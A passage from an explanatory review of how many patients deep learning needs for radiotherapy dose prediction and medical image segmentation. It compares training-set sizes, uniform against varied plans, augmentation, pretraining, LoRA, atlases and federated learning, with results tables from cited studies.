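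The team trained a U-Net with additional connections between its layers on 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 patients, and set aside another 100 for validation and 150 for testing. They tried five sizes of the network, which shrink the image in two to six steps. Every size became more accurate with each larger training set, and none had levelled off by 1,000 patients.

With 1,000 patients, the networks with four, five and six levels did about equally well. These are the results for the six-level network, as predicted minus reference values in percentage points:

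| Metric | Median difference | Middle half of the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the target receiving at least 95% of the prescribed dose | 0.01 | −0.06 to 0.15 |
| Share of the rectum receiving at least 75 Gy | 0.01 | −0.20 to 0.29 |
| Share of the bladder receiving at least 65 Gy | −0.02 | −0.27 to 0.27 |

The medians are close to zero because overestimates and underestimates balance out, so the ranges are more informative. The error in the rectum was under 0.3 percentage points for half of the patients, which would hardly affect a clinical decision, but it was larger for the other half. Each prediction took about 1.2 seconds, and according to the paper, this accuracy may be adequate for instantaneous planning.

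An earlier study from the same group, *Is more and bigger also better?* (Van Genderingen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), makes a weaker case for more data. It trained networks on 56, 140, 280 and 561 patients from a prostate cancer trial, again with automatically generated plans, and tested them on 109. Even the networks trained on 56 patients did well, and a tenfold increase in patients reduced error only slightly. Increasing the network size from 1.1 million to 3 million weights helped more. In some organs, additional patients could not make up for using the smaller network.

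The two results are compatible, because performance can keep improving slowly as patients are added, and sensitive tests can detect gains of a fraction of a percentage point. For a department with 50 prostate patients and uniform plans, the 2023 result is probably more useful, because it suggests that the department can train a workable network. The 2025 result is a reason not to assume that the network has learned all it can.

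### Why it doesn't flatten like an organ curve

The segmentation curves for large organs flattened at a few hundred patients or fewer. Label consistency may explain the difference from dose prediction. People outline the same organ differently, and once a network's errors are about as large as those differences, its score no longer shows further improvement. Erasmus-iCycle applies the same priorities to every patient, so two patients with the same anatomy should get nearly the same dose. The variance term in the formula above is then close to zero, and a small improvement in the network shows up in its score.

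The task itself may also contribute. One scan contains many examples of an organ's edge but only one example of how the target, bladder and rectum are arranged. The dose to the rectum depends on the size and position of all three, so a network may need many patients to cover the possible combinations, even when it has learned what a typical dose map looks like.

The choice of metric may explain part of the difference. Small edge errors barely change the Dice score of a large organ, whereas dose-volume error can keep shrinking towards zero. The Rotterdam researchers might well have found a plateau if they had called the curve flat once the gain fell below a clinically relevant amount.

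The Rotterdam study doesn't separate these explanations. A direct test would train networks on the same patients at several training sizes, once with automatic plans and once with clinicians' plans. A smaller study has done something close to that.

### Uniform plans against more plans

*Deep learning dose prediction for IMRT of esophageal cancer* (2021) used 56 clinical cases that varied in planner, machine and beam arrangement. The researchers then outlined and planned all 56 again under one fixed protocol, which gave them a variable and a uniform dataset for the same patients.

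With 26 patients, the network trained on uniform plans had smaller errors than the one trained on clinical plans, by 0.2 Gy for the target's D95, 1.2 Gy for the mean heart dose and 3.3 percentage points for the share of the lungs receiving at least 5 Gy. Going from 26 to 56 patients lowered the average voxel error by 0.13 Gy for the uniform plans but raised it by 0.20 Gy for the clinical ones.

Adding patients made the predictions worse here because it also added variety. The 26 patients all had the same machine and beam setup, but the full clinical collection did not. The paper concludes that a small set may be enough if its plans are uniform. *Deep-Learning-Based Dose Predictor for Glioblastoma*, a study of an aggressive brain tumour, similarly found that limited data can give satisfactory results when there is a clearly defined treatment protocol.

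A few dozen uniform plans don't always beat a larger mixed set, though. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy Improvement Method Based on Characteristic Database Classification for IMRT Dose Prediction*, had 325 cervical cancer plans with seven or nine beams from various angles. They tested three networks on nine patients who all had the same seven beams:

| Training plans | Error in the target's D95 | Error in organs' mean dose |
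|---|---|---|
| 46 with the same beams as the test patients | 0.96% | 2.63% |
| 258 with mixed beams and patient positions | 1.39% | 2.33% |
| All 258 first, then the matching 46 | 0.76% | 2.18% |

The errors are percentages of the prescribed dose, 50.4 Gy. The network trained on the matching plans predicted the target dose better, while the one trained on the mixed plans predicted the organ doses better. The network trained on both in turn did best on both measures, but with nine test patients none of these differences is reliable.

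Peng and colleagues also gave networks a beam mask, an additional channel that marks the path of each beam through the body. With 213 seven-beam plans from various angles, the mask cut the average error in organs' mean dose from 3.85% to 2.70%. With 46 matching plans, it cut the error from 3.21% to 2.18%. Peng and colleagues present the 2.18% result as a success for a small, uniform dataset. But the network in the table's last row has the same error, and they say that they carried their best training strategy over to later experiments, so the network trained on the 46 plans had probably trained on the full collection first.

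Training only on matching plans also stopped helping when there were too few of them. Only 21 plans had nine beams, and adding seven-beam plans to the training set improved nearly every measure on nine-beam patients. For patients lying face down, however, training on 45 matching plans worked better than training on 258 mixed ones, reducing errors in the mean dose to the bladder and rectum by 0.8 and 0.5 percentage points.

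### Altered patients with new plans

Besides making plans consistent, an automated planning system can plan treatments for synthetic patients. This is the clearest exception so far to the rule that the number of patients limits generalisation.

Van Genderingen, Nomer and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomical augmentation and automated planning for high accuracy deep learning dose prediction*, worked with 1,250 head-and-neck cancer patients and kept 500 for testing. From each of 150 other patients, they made new cases by expanding or shrinking each of the two targets evenly by 5 or 10 mm, or leaving it unchanged. These five options per target give 25 combinations, including the original, so each patient could supply up to 24 altered versions. After the team excluded those that weren't feasible, 3,541 remained, and the planning system made a new plan for each.

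The team compared three training sets with the same network and the same ordinary augmentation (flips and quarter turns):

| Real patients available | Cases used to fit the weights | Cases used for validation |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 125 real | 25 real |
| 150 | 3,541 altered | 150 real |
| 750 | 625 real | 125 real |

Adding the altered cases to the 150 real patients lowered the median errors in the dose metrics by 34% on average, and the range covering the middle half of the errors narrowed by 31%. The results were very similar to those of the network trained on 750 real patients.

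Enlarging the target by 10 mm changes the correct dose throughout the neck, because the target is now closer to the salivary glands and the spinal cord. The planning system recalculates the compromise between covering the target and sparing these organs, which gives the network a new example of how dose depends on anatomy. Ordinary augmentation could not have produced such an example. Rotating a patient's scan also rotates the dose, so the network learns only that orientation is irrelevant.

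For dose prediction, some of the variation between patients can be produced artificially. A team can change the target size and obtain a correct label from software. Organ segmentation has no comparable tool, because the label depends on the patient's real tissue. The altered cases add no variation in body shape, organs or tumour location, all of which still came from 150 people. The close match with 750 patients suggests that this variation matters less for the dose than one might expect, at least within one hospital.

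The evidence comes from a conference abstract, which omits much of the detail a full paper would give. The comparison slightly favours the altered cases, because versions of all 150 patients were used to fit the weights, compared with only 125 patients in the ordinary run. That is unlikely to explain a 34% improvement. A larger uncertainty for small studies is that van Genderingen and colleagues started from 150 patients. With 30, the altered cases would be based on far fewer necks. The method also requires a planning system that can produce thousands of good plans without human help, and the network learns only that system's style.

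### Borrowing from another hospital or another part of the body

A department without an automated planner can fine-tune a network trained elsewhere by continuing its training on the department's own patients. Norouzi Kandalan and colleagues did this to adapt a network to new planning styles. They first trained it on 108 prostate patients from their hospital in Texas, then adapted it to three other styles used in the same hospital, with 14 to 29 patients each, and to a European hospital's style, with 20 patients. They froze the first half of the network, assuming that it captured anatomy, and retrained the second half on the new plans.

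They tested the network for the European hospital on 40 further patients. Before adaptation, the network overestimated the target dose and missed the spikes of low dose that this hospital's 23-beam starting arrangement produces. These are some of the errors against the hospital's own plans:

| Metric | Original network | After training on 20 local patients |
|---|---|---|
| Target, mean dose | 6.9% | 1.6% |
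| Bladder, mean dose | 7.8% | 1.8% |
| Rectum, mean dose | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Rectum, maximum dose | 5.6% | 1.1% |

All of these improvements were statistically significant except the one in mean rectal dose. The hospital's other internal styles had only two to five test patients each, too few to judge.

Norouzi Kandalan and colleagues don't report results for a network trained from scratch on the 20 European patients, so it is hard to tell how much transfer learning helped. The plans for those patients were uniform because Erasmus-iCycle made them, and 20 uniform plans might have given a fair result without transfer learning.

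Mashayekhi, Ramirez Tapia and colleagues (2021), in *Site-Agnostic 3D Dose Distribution Prediction with Deep Learning Neural Networks*, made that comparison between parts of the body instead of hospitals. They trained a network on 54 prostate patients with 1,200 plans each. Without further training, its error on head-and-neck patients was 24% of the prescribed dose for the target's D98, the dose that 98% of the target receives. They then fine-tuned it on 1, 4, 10, 14, 23 or 32 head-and-neck patients, with eight plans each, and trained a network from scratch on the same cases. They repeated the training ten times at each size. The fine-tuned network had the lowest error on small training sets, but by 32 patients it had no clear advantage over the one trained from scratch.

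Their network's input included the dose-volume histogram that the physician wanted for each organ, spread over the organ's voxels according to their distance from the target. This input already contained the planner's compromise between target and organs, which an ordinary dose-prediction network has to infer. The experiment therefore probably underestimates how many patients a network needs when it receives only the anatomy. The test set also had only 10 patients.

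Wang and colleagues studied two new head-and-neck radiotherapy techniques for which few plans exist. Conventional treatment covers the lymph node areas of the whole neck. The first new technique treats only suspicious nodes, with a 5 mm margin around the tumour. The second also adjusts the plan every day and cuts the margin to 1 or 2 mm. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 80 conventional patients, then fine-tuned it with 35 plans for the first technique or 7 for the second. Each test had 10 patients.

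| Network | Target error, nodes-only (35 plans) | Organ error, nodes-only (35 plans) | Target error, daily adaptive (7 plans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, not adapted | 2.29% | 3.65% | 2.38% |
| New plans only | 1.10% | 3.39% | 2.86% |
| Conventional, then fine-tuned | 0.71% | 3.21% | 0.86% |

The figures are errors in mean dose as a percentage of 70 Gy, so the fine-tuned network's 0.71% is about 0.5 Gy. Fine-tuning predicted the target dose significantly better than either alternative. Training from scratch on only seven plans gave larger target errors than using the conventional network unchanged. For the organs, the improvement of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points in the nodes-only test was not significant and would matter little in practice. Organ errors also remained about four times as large as target errors.

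A network can plausibly correct the dose inside the target after seeing a few plans, because the prescription largely determines that dose. Organ doses depend on individual anatomy and the planner's compromises, and seven or 35 patients provide few examples of either.

### When one number is all a clinic needs

Some clinical questions don't require a dose map. Before pelvic radiotherapy, a surgeon can move a young woman's ovaries higher in the abdomen to protect them, and the team then wants to know how much dose they will still receive. *Ovarian dose prediction after ovarian transposition in cervical cancer* (An, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the mean dose to an ovary, using data from 51 such patients with 100 ovaries. The five-fold cross-validation kept both ovaries of a patient in the same fold.

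The simplest was a formula with two fitted numbers:

mean dose in Gy = 14.38 − 3.3 × ln(distance from the target in mm)

The first model predicted about 3.2 Gy at 30 mm from the target and about 9.1 Gy at 5 mm. The second was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many simple decision trees, and it used four measurements of distance, overlap, depth and volume. The third was a 3D U-Net that predicted the entire dose map, which An and colleagues averaged over the ovary.

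| Model | Mean error (Gy) | Median error (Gy) | Root mean square error (Gy) | Mean error, 17 mm or more from target | Mean error, under 17 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance formula | 0.89 | 0.58 | 1.47 | 0.50 | 1.83 |
| Random forest | 0.80 | 0.37 | 1.76 | 0.39 | 1.81 |
| 3D U-Net | 0.89 | 0.37 | 2.11 | 0.49 | 1.87 |

On a typical ovary, the U-Net was as accurate as the random forest, but it made a few large mistakes, which weigh heavily in the root mean square error. The distance formula, which has only a slope and a starting point to learn, made the fewest large mistakes.

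The comparison is somewhat unfair to the U-Net. An and colleagues didn't tune it extensively, but they chose the random forest's settings using all the patients, although a check suggested that this made little difference. They also set aside part of each training set to decide when to stop training the U-Net, which left about 33 patients for fitting its weights. The statistics are unclear as well. They write that the random forest and the U-Net did not differ significantly, but their table gives a p-value of 0.027 for this comparison, almost the same as the 0.026 they count as significant for the random forest against the formula.

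None of the models worked well for the 29 ovaries closest to the target, where the dose falls steeply and planners choose different compromises. This is a serious weakness because the group included every ovary that received more than 6 Gy, the level An and colleagues associate with a moderate risk of ovarian failure. They recommend manual planning for these patients. A team that has 50 patients and needs to predict only one number should at least try a formula before a network. A U-Net is worth using if the team also needs the dose everywhere else.

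### Diffusion models in 2026

Recent dose-prediction work has moved towards diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a dose map in small steps, guided by the patient's anatomy. They can return one plausible plan with the sharp edges of a real one, whereas an ordinary network returns the average of the acceptable plans. Starting from different noise can produce a different plan.

LaDose, the diffusion model of Boyer-Chammard and colleagues, uses this to handle disagreement between planners. They trained and tested it on their collection of 900 plans from five centres, which vary in style. Clinicians can shift the prediction towards covering the target or sparing the organs without retraining the model. The median absolute error was 1.18 Gy, and LaDose was the only one of six models without a systematic bias. In a blinded review, senior clinicians rated 14 of 15 plans built from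 its predictions acceptable without editing. Such reviews are a better test of a model that can produce several plans, because voxel error rises whenever a plan differs from the reference, even if the plan is good.

Diffusion models seem to need a lot of data or a good starting point. In *Any2Any 3D Diffusion Models with Knowledge Transfer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one on the public collection of 2,878 automatically generated plans for the head and neck and the lung. Trained from scratch, it had a mean absolute error of 2.58 Gy on the validation plans, worse than the 2.03 Gy of the best ordinary network from an earlier competition. Starting from a pretrained video-generation model reduced the error to 2.07 Gy. The diffusion model beat the ordinary network, with an error of 1.90 Gy, only after it was also trained to predict any of the inputs from the others. On the test plans,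 its error was 1.93 Gy, compared with 2.07 Gy for the ordinary network.

They then fine-tuned it for prostate cancer, where it reached 1.01 Gy, compared with 1.37 Gy for the best competing network. The 5,100 prostate training plans included cases with altered outlines that software had replanned, much like the Rotterdam cases.

DoseBridge is a diffusion model designed for the small datasets that most hospitals have. Zhang, Cong and colleagues trained it on 42 lung cancer patients who had received proton therapy at one hospital, and tested it on 10. To make the most of so few patients, they start the diffusion process from the patient's CT scan instead of from noise, so the model doesn't have to generate the outline of the body and the empty space around it. They also supply a beam mask and process the scan slice by slice. When they changed only the mask, the predicted entry paths moved with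 the beams while the high dose stayed on the target.

The mean absolute error was 4.17 Gy for a prescription of 60 Gy, lower than for the two comparison networks. Over the 10 patients, the mean error in the predicted share of the lung receiving at least 20 Gy was only −0.08 percentage points, but the standard deviation was 3.8 points. If a plan would give 28% of a patient's lung that dose, an overestimate of one standard deviation would put the prediction at about 32%. This is above a limit of 30% and could lead the team to reject an acceptable beam arrangement.

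## What can make up for a lack of patients?

A network can learn to outline a liver or a bone from about ten labelled patients, and sometimes from three, if something else makes up for the missing data. Usually, another team has already trained the network on other patients. Lesions still need far more labelled examples, and no remedy reliably works for unusual anatomy.

Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, separates two shortages that papers often treat as one. Labels are scarce because outlining takes an expert's time. Small datasets also lack coverage, since rare diseases, atypical anatomy and severe image artefacts seldom appear in a small group of patients. Zhu argues that better use of a few examples cannot recover anatomy that is missing from them. The paper is a position piece without experiments, but most remedies do help more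 with scarce labels than with poor coverage.

### Altered copies of the same patients

Augmentation changes the training scans. If a change moves tissue, the outline is changed in the same way. Rotating a scan trains the network to ignore orientation. Shifting its brightness or adding noise imitates a different scanner. The software usually makes new random changes each time it reuses a scan, so the network rarely trains on the same image twice.

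The gain depends on what the small training set lacks. Stronger augmentation restored the Norwegian substantia nigra network's performance on Canadian scans because the scans of its 56 training patients lacked variety in scanners, and artificial blur and uneven brightness can imitate the differences between scanners.

Rotating or stretching the training scans does not add new kinds of disease. A rotated healthy liver is still a healthy liver, and a stretched tumour keeps its texture and its place in the organ. If none of 30 patients has a tumour that has grown into a vein, none of the altered copies of their scans will show one.

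Some changes to the training images also teach the network something false. Ekman, Barakat and Heiberg (2025), in *Generalizable deep learning framework for 3D medical image segmentation*, turned off mirroring for a network that separates the lower jaw from the rest of the skull. Both are bone and look alike on CT, so the network needs their positions to tell them apart, and mirroring can change those positions.

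### Bone from three patients

Ekman and colleagues designed their framework for hospitals that print 3D models before surgery. It trains a plain 2D U-Net from scratch, without data from other patients. The network processes slices from three directions, and the software averages the three results for each voxel. Depending on the task, augmentation includes rotations of up to 45 degrees, scaling by 0.6 to 1.4, artificial streaks, and brightness shifts of up to 100 Hounsfield units.

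A network trained to segment bone on CT reached Dice scores of 0.92 with 3 training patients, 0.92 with 5, 0.94 with 10, 0.93 with 20 and 0.94 with 40, tested each time on the same 13 other patients. Each score comes from a single training run, so the small differences between neighbouring sizes may be chance. Every run used augmentation, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the result is due to it.

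Bone probably needs few patients because it is bright on CT throughout the body, and one patient supplies many examples of its edge. The network scored 0.95 on a knee although its training set contained no knees. Ekman and colleagues conclude that the network classifies tissue by local texture and brightness and doesn't learn anatomy.

The two-point gain from training on 40 patients instead of 3 was also uneven. It was largest for the four of the 13 test patients on whom the three-patient network had done worst. On three others, the 40-patient network did slightly worse than the three-patient one. A surgeon planning a complicated operation is more likely to have a patient like those four.

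The framework's other networks, each trained on 15 to 32 patients, failed in ways that fit this pattern. One marked a liver as part of the heart because the liver was unusually bright with contrast agent. The worst lung result came from a baby hours old, whose scan had intensities outside the normal range.

### Starting from other patients' scans

Fine-tuning helped dose-prediction networks adapt to new hospitals and techniques, and it also works for segmentation. Pretraining on a large collection of images gives the network weights that already respond to edges, textures and organ shapes. It then needs the few local patients mainly to learn what to outline and how.

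*Transfer learning for auto-segmentation of 17 organs-at-risk* measured how many local patients pretraining can replace. The researchers pretrained a separate 3D U-Net for each organ on public scans, with 83 to 1,053 outlines per organ, and fine-tuned it on patients from a cancer centre in Melbourne. They compared these networks with others trained only on Melbourne patients, increasing the number of patients in steps from five to all of them.

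| Melbourne patients needed to match the pretrained network | Organs |
|---|---|
| 5 to 42 | Both cochleas, both brachial plexuses (nerves to the arms), oral cavity |
| 123 to 196 | Brain, left lens, lower jaw, both submandibular glands |
| Not matched with all available patients | Brainstem, right lens, both optic nerves, both parotid glands, spinal cord |

"Match" here means the difference was no longer statistically significant. The thresholds are rough, since the left and right lens fall into different rows even though they are mirror images. The pretrained networks were ahead by at most 0.02 in Dice score when all the Melbourne patients were in the training set, so pretraining mattered mainly when there were few local patients.

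Pretraining hardly helped with the oral cavity, where the network trained only on public data did particularly badly. Of the public outlines, 53% did not follow the guideline that the Melbourne centre used, because clinicians had drawn them before the guideline existed. A network trained on five local patients outlined the oral cavity better than the one trained on all the public oral cavity outlines.

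Outlines are expensive, so many teams now pretrain on scans without them. In masked autoencoding, a common form of self-supervised pretraining, the software hides parts of a scan and trains the network to fill them in. This works with any archive of scans, but it doesn't teach the network where a doctor would draw a boundary. Outlined scans appear to teach the network more per scan. *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025) found that a model pretrained on outlined scans needed 50% fewer new outlines of organs and tumours than one pretrained on scans without outlines.

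Semi-supervised learning can also train directly on unlabelled scans from a hospital's own archive. One version trains two networks and pushes them to agree on the unlabelled scans. Semi-supervised methods need a reasonable number of these additional scans. *BoundarySeg* (2025) tested several methods on the left atrium with four labelled and four unlabelled scans. One did worse than training on the four labelled scans alone. Two others gained less than three Dice points, and one of these varied by 7.7 points between repeated runs.

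### How pretrained models compare with nnU-Net

Portafaix, Létourneau-Guillon and Kadoury (2026), in *GALA-3D*, pretrained networks on 25,414 unlabelled abdominal CT scans. They then fine-tuned them on one labelled scan, 1%, 10% or all of the training scans in each of seven public CT datasets. These are the Dice scores of their smaller network, with and without pretraining, on three of the datasets:

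| Target | Labelled training scans (approximate) | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney and kidney tumours | 1 | 0.177 | 0.444 |
| | 34 | 0.526 | 0.758 |
| | 342 | 0.704 | 0.845 |
| Pancreas and pancreatic tumours | 1 | 0.089 | 0.342 |
| | 20 | 0.339 | 0.544 |
| | 197 | 0.589 | 0.660 |
| Colon tumours | 1 | 0.023 | 0.093 |
| | 9 | 0.095 | 0.324 |
| | 88 | 0.327 | 0.497 |

For colon tumours, training on nine labelled scans after pretraining gave the same score as training on 88 without it. Averaged over all seven datasets, pretraining added about 16 Dice points with either one labelled scan or 10% of the labelled scans, and about 7 with all of them.

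The pretraining scans also have to resemble the target scans. Portafaix and colleagues found that pretraining on head CT instead of abdominal CT raised the score for bleeding in the brain from 0.479 to 0.529 with about three labelled scans, and from 0.624 to 0.663 with about 25.

The gain from pretraining is probably smaller for a team that would otherwise train nnU-Net from scratch. Portafaix and colleagues used a transformer, a type of network that tends to need a lot of data when trained from scratch. They left out nnU-Net because it changes the architecture, preprocessing and training together, which would have obscured the effect of pretraining. That is a sound reason in a study of pretraining methods, but a hospital needs to know whether a pretrained model beats the best tool it already has.

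In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained networks on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes from 125 sources. They compared these networks and earlier pretrained models with an nnU-Net trained from scratch, using 34 segmentation datasets. None of the earlier models beat the nnU-Net, but their own convolutional network did, by an average of 1.9 Dice points. In a separate test on six datasets with only ten training cases, pretraining added an average of three points over training from scratch.

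The pancreas shows why nnU-Net is hard to beat. In one public dataset, the scans have thick slices, and nnU-Net adapts the network's layers to them. Harsy and colleagues report these Dice scores:

| Network | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed design | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Design adapted to the dataset | 0.637 | 0.670 |

Adapting the design helped more here than pretraining, and doing both gave the best result. An earlier pretrained model with a fixed design can therefore perform worse than nnU-Net even if its pretraining helped.

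Pretraining helped more when the test scans came from a different dataset than the training scans. In seven tests where Harsy and colleagues fine-tuned on one dataset and tested on another, the pretrained network averaged 0.749 and the one trained from scratch averaged 0.704. Pretraining exposes a network to scanners and patients that the local set lacks, which matters less when the test patients come from the same hospital.

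Choosing a pretrained model is also difficult. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 pretrained models and two untrained ones on 14 tasks. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine segmentation tasks. The best model for multiple sclerosis lesions ranked 21st of 23 for brain arteries. A team could fine-tune several models and keep the best, but with a few dozen patients it has few cases to spare for comparing them.

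### Ten patients and a small correction

The largest pretrained models have hundreds of millions of weights. Fine-tuning all of them on ten patients takes a lot of computing, and the model can easily memorise the ten. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction instead. A network keeps most of its weights in tables called matrices, and LoRA replaces a matrix W with

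W′ = W + B × A

If W is an m × n matrix, then B is m × r and A is r × n, where r, called the rank, is small. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million weights, but with r = 16, B and A together have only 32,000, or 3.2% as many. Training changes only B and A. Their product is the same size as W but can change it in only 16 independent ways, which limits how closely the model can fit the peculiarities of a few patients.

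Nagaraju, Abrahamsen and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Cases Are All You Need*, used LoRA to adapt MedSAM3, a general model that outlines a structure named in text. They trained 18.5 million of its 859 million weights, about 2%. They made separate CT and MRI versions for each of five abdominal organs, training each on 1, 2, 5 or 10 labelled cases from one public collection and testing it on another, AMOS22. They compared these versions with TotalSegmentator and MRSegmentator, two specialist tools that other groups had trained on more than 1,000 scans each.

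| Organ and scan | MedSAM3, not adapted | MedSAM3, ten cases | TotalSegmentator | MRSegmentator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver, CT | 0.545 | 0.928 | 0.951 | 0.959 |
| Liver, MRI | 0.331 | 0.927 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Kidneys, CT | 0.242 | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.925 |
| Kidneys, MRI | 0.140 | 0.884 | 0.875 | 0.944 |
| Spleen, CT | 0.249 | 0.898 | 0.924 | 0.952 |
| Spleen, MRI | 0.111 | 0.845 | 0.712 | 0.935 |
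| Pancreas, CT | 0.084 | 0.711 | 0.624 | 0.811 |
| Pancreas, MRI | 0.030 | 0.671 | 0.505 | 0.788 |

With ten cases, an almost useless model came close to the specialist tools on the liver and kidneys. MRSegmentator was still better in every row, by about ten points on the pancreas.

Nagaraju and colleagues emphasise the gallbladder results most. The adapted model scored 0.684 on CT and 0.593 on MRI, while both specialist tools scored below 0.001. They attribute this to differences between the datasets, but a mix-up in the numbers that stand for each organ is more likely, because two separately built tools that outline the pancreas on the same scans are unlikely to miss nearly every gallbladder. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for the adapted model.

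nnU-Net, trained from scratch on ten cases, scored only 0.11 for the spleen on MRI and 0.39 for the pancreas on CT. The first figure is surprisingly low, considering that nnU-Net reached 0.84 on Wilms tumours with ten children. The change of dataset between training and testing probably accounts for part of the gap. nnU-Net also fitted its weights to only eight of the ten cases, because it held back a fifth for validation.

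The paper's data don't support its claim that performance saturates at ten cases. Going from one case to five improved the average Dice score by 10.6% on CT and 24.2% on MRI, and going from five to ten added 4.4% and 3.5%. The team never adapted the model on more than ten cases, so they cannot know where performance levels off.

The choice of the ten cases may matter too. The versions trained on CT did better on MRI scans of the spleen and pancreas than those trained on MRI, scoring 0.900 against 0.845 on the spleen. Training and testing on the same type of scan should have favoured the MRI versions, so the CT training cases may have been better examples.

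Ten cases were less adequate for the heart. Nagaraju and colleagues trained on scans from one hospital and tested on 20 from others. Scores were 0.909 on CT and 0.820 on MRI for the left ventricle, but 0.785 and 0.637 for the right ventricle, which has a thin wall and a more variable shape. The best entries in a competition with 86 training cases reached 0.928 and 0.914 for the right ventricle.

### One labelled patient as an atlas

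An atlas is a scan with labelled organ outlines that can be transferred to other patients. Registration software stretches and bends the atlas until it lines up with a new scan, then applies the same deformation to the outlines. This needs only one labelled patient because the software aligns two images and doesn't have to learn what an organ looks like. The transferred outlines are usually roughly right but imprecise at the edges.

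Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas is Your Perfect Context*, combine an atlas with a general segmentation model. Such models normally need a person to click on the target, and they do badly on structures that were rare in their training data. With five clicks, one of them scored 0.88 on the whole brain but 0.27 on the small organs near it that radiotherapy has to spare. The method replaces the clicks in three steps:

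1. The software registers the atlas to the new patient, which gives a rough outline.
2. The general model receives this outline as a prompt and draws a more detailed one. Its weights stay fixed.
3. A small network combines the two outlines, voxel by voxel.

The last step uses the formula

final = model + K × (atlas − model)

where K is a number between 0 and 1 that the small network estimates for each voxel. If the model gives a voxel a 0.2 probability of belonging to the organ, the atlas gives 0.9, and K is 0.5, the final value is 0.55. A K near 1 means that the atlas is more reliable at that spot. The small network trains on each new patient during use and needs no further labelled cases.

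Across six datasets, including head-and-neck organs, pelvic bones and blood vessels, the gains were largest for small and delicate structures. These usually sit in a predictable place, which an atlas provides. However, a healthy atlas contains no tumours, and it still shows structures that a patient may have had surgically removed.

### Training together without sharing scans

The most direct remedy is to use more patients from more hospitals, which privacy rules often prevent. In federated learning, the scans stay where they are and the network travels:

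1. A central server sends the same network to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains it on its own patients for a short time.
3. The hospitals send back their changed weights, not their images.
4. The server averages the weights, giving hospitals with more data more influence, and sends out the result for the next round.

If hospital k has n_k training cases out of N in total, and its weights after training are w_k, the new shared weights are the sum of (n_k / N) × w_k over all hospitals.

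Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Federated learning in medicine*, tested this on 210 brain tumour patients from a public dataset, grouped by the ten hospitals that supplied them, with 4 to 88 patients each. The network outlined the whole tumour region on MRI, and the team evaluated it on 55 further patients from the dataset and on patients from two outside hospitals.

| Training data | Public test set (55) | Washington University (18) | MD Anderson (29) |
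|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, average of ten | 0.732 | 0.666 | 0.705 |
| Largest hospital alone (88 patients) | 0.826 | 0.731 | 0.773 |
| Federated, all ten | 0.858 | 0.771 | 0.820 |
| All scans pooled in one place | 0.863 | 0.782 | 0.828 |

Federated training came within about one Dice point of training on pooled scans, but took about 2.3 times as many passes over the data. Sheller and colleagues also tried passing the network from hospital to hospital, which made it partly forget what it had learned at earlier ones. One pass through all ten hospitals gave a Dice score of 0.833 on the public test set. Repeated cycles raised this to 0.855, but the results were less stable.

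Small hospitals gained much more than the largest. The hospital with 22 patients scored 0.614 alone and gained 24 points from the federation, while the one with 88 gained three. But size wasn't decisive. A hospital with only five patients scored 0.751 alone, better than those with 22 and 34. As with pretraining, the federation helped most on patients from elsewhere. On each hospital's own held-out patients, the federated network was on average only 2.6% better than the local one.

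This experiment had favourable conditions, because the scans had gone through the same preparation and experts at every hospital had followed one outlining protocol. If hospitals outlined the oral cavity by different rules, federated training would average those rules into the network's weights, and nobody could compare the images to find out why the results were poor. Federated learning also leaves some privacy risk. Sheller and colleagues warn that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct an approximation of training data from a network's weights, and that a dishonest participant could tamper with training to make this easier.

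### Are a few cases enough?

Claims about a few cases usually count only the patients whose outlines directly adjusted the weights for the new task. Most of these studies depended on many others:

| Study | Labelled patients behind the claim | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ekman and colleagues | 3 | None |
| Nagaraju and colleagues | 10 per organ and scan type | MedSAM3's large training collection, and 60 labelled scans for developing the training settings |
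| Portafaix and colleagues | 1 | 25,414 unlabelled scans, and about 10 to 49 labelled ones for deciding when to stop training |
| Zhang, Yu and colleagues | 1 | Those in the general model's training data |

A hospital does not need to collect patients for pretraining if someone else has released the model. The labelled scans used for choosing settings are a bigger problem. A team with only one labelled patient cannot check when to stop training, so its results will probably be worse than those of Portafaix and colleagues. Nagaraju and colleagues, however, fixed their settings before the final runs, and another team could reuse them without any validation patients.

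The number of labelled patients a network needs also depends on the target. Bone, liver and kidney have clear edges and look much the same in most people, so three to ten labelled patients can be enough for a useful first outline. For colon tumours, one labelled scan gave a Dice score below 0.1 even with the best pretraining, and 88 scans gave only about 0.5. These tumours vary in position, size and shape between patients, so the network learns something new from each one.

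Unusual patients are the hardest test for these methods. If everyone in a small training set has two kidneys, rotating and brightening the scans never produces a patient with one. An atlas with two kidneys may place an outline where such a patient has only bowel. A pretraining set of 25,000 abdominal scans almost certainly included people with one kidney, but without outlines to show how a doctor would handle them. Federated training helps if another hospital has treated such a patient and outlined the scan.

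A hospital could instead ask a doctor to check the unusual patients. That requires software that can identify which scans are likely to be outlined wrongly, and Zhu points out that measures of how unusual a scan looks don't measure this. Software that relied on them would ask doctors to check odd-looking but easy scans, and would miss confident mistakes on scans that look ordinary.

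## How do scores change when the same patient is in training and test data?

Scores almost always go up, and with a few dozen patients they can rise from chance to nearly 100%. A network that has trained on some of a person's slices can recognise that person's other slices by their anatomy, or by traces the scanner left, and repeat the answer it learned. This is one form of leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches a model during training or selection. Splitting the data by patient, so that all of a person's slices are in the same set, prevents this form.

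### Recognising the person instead of the disease

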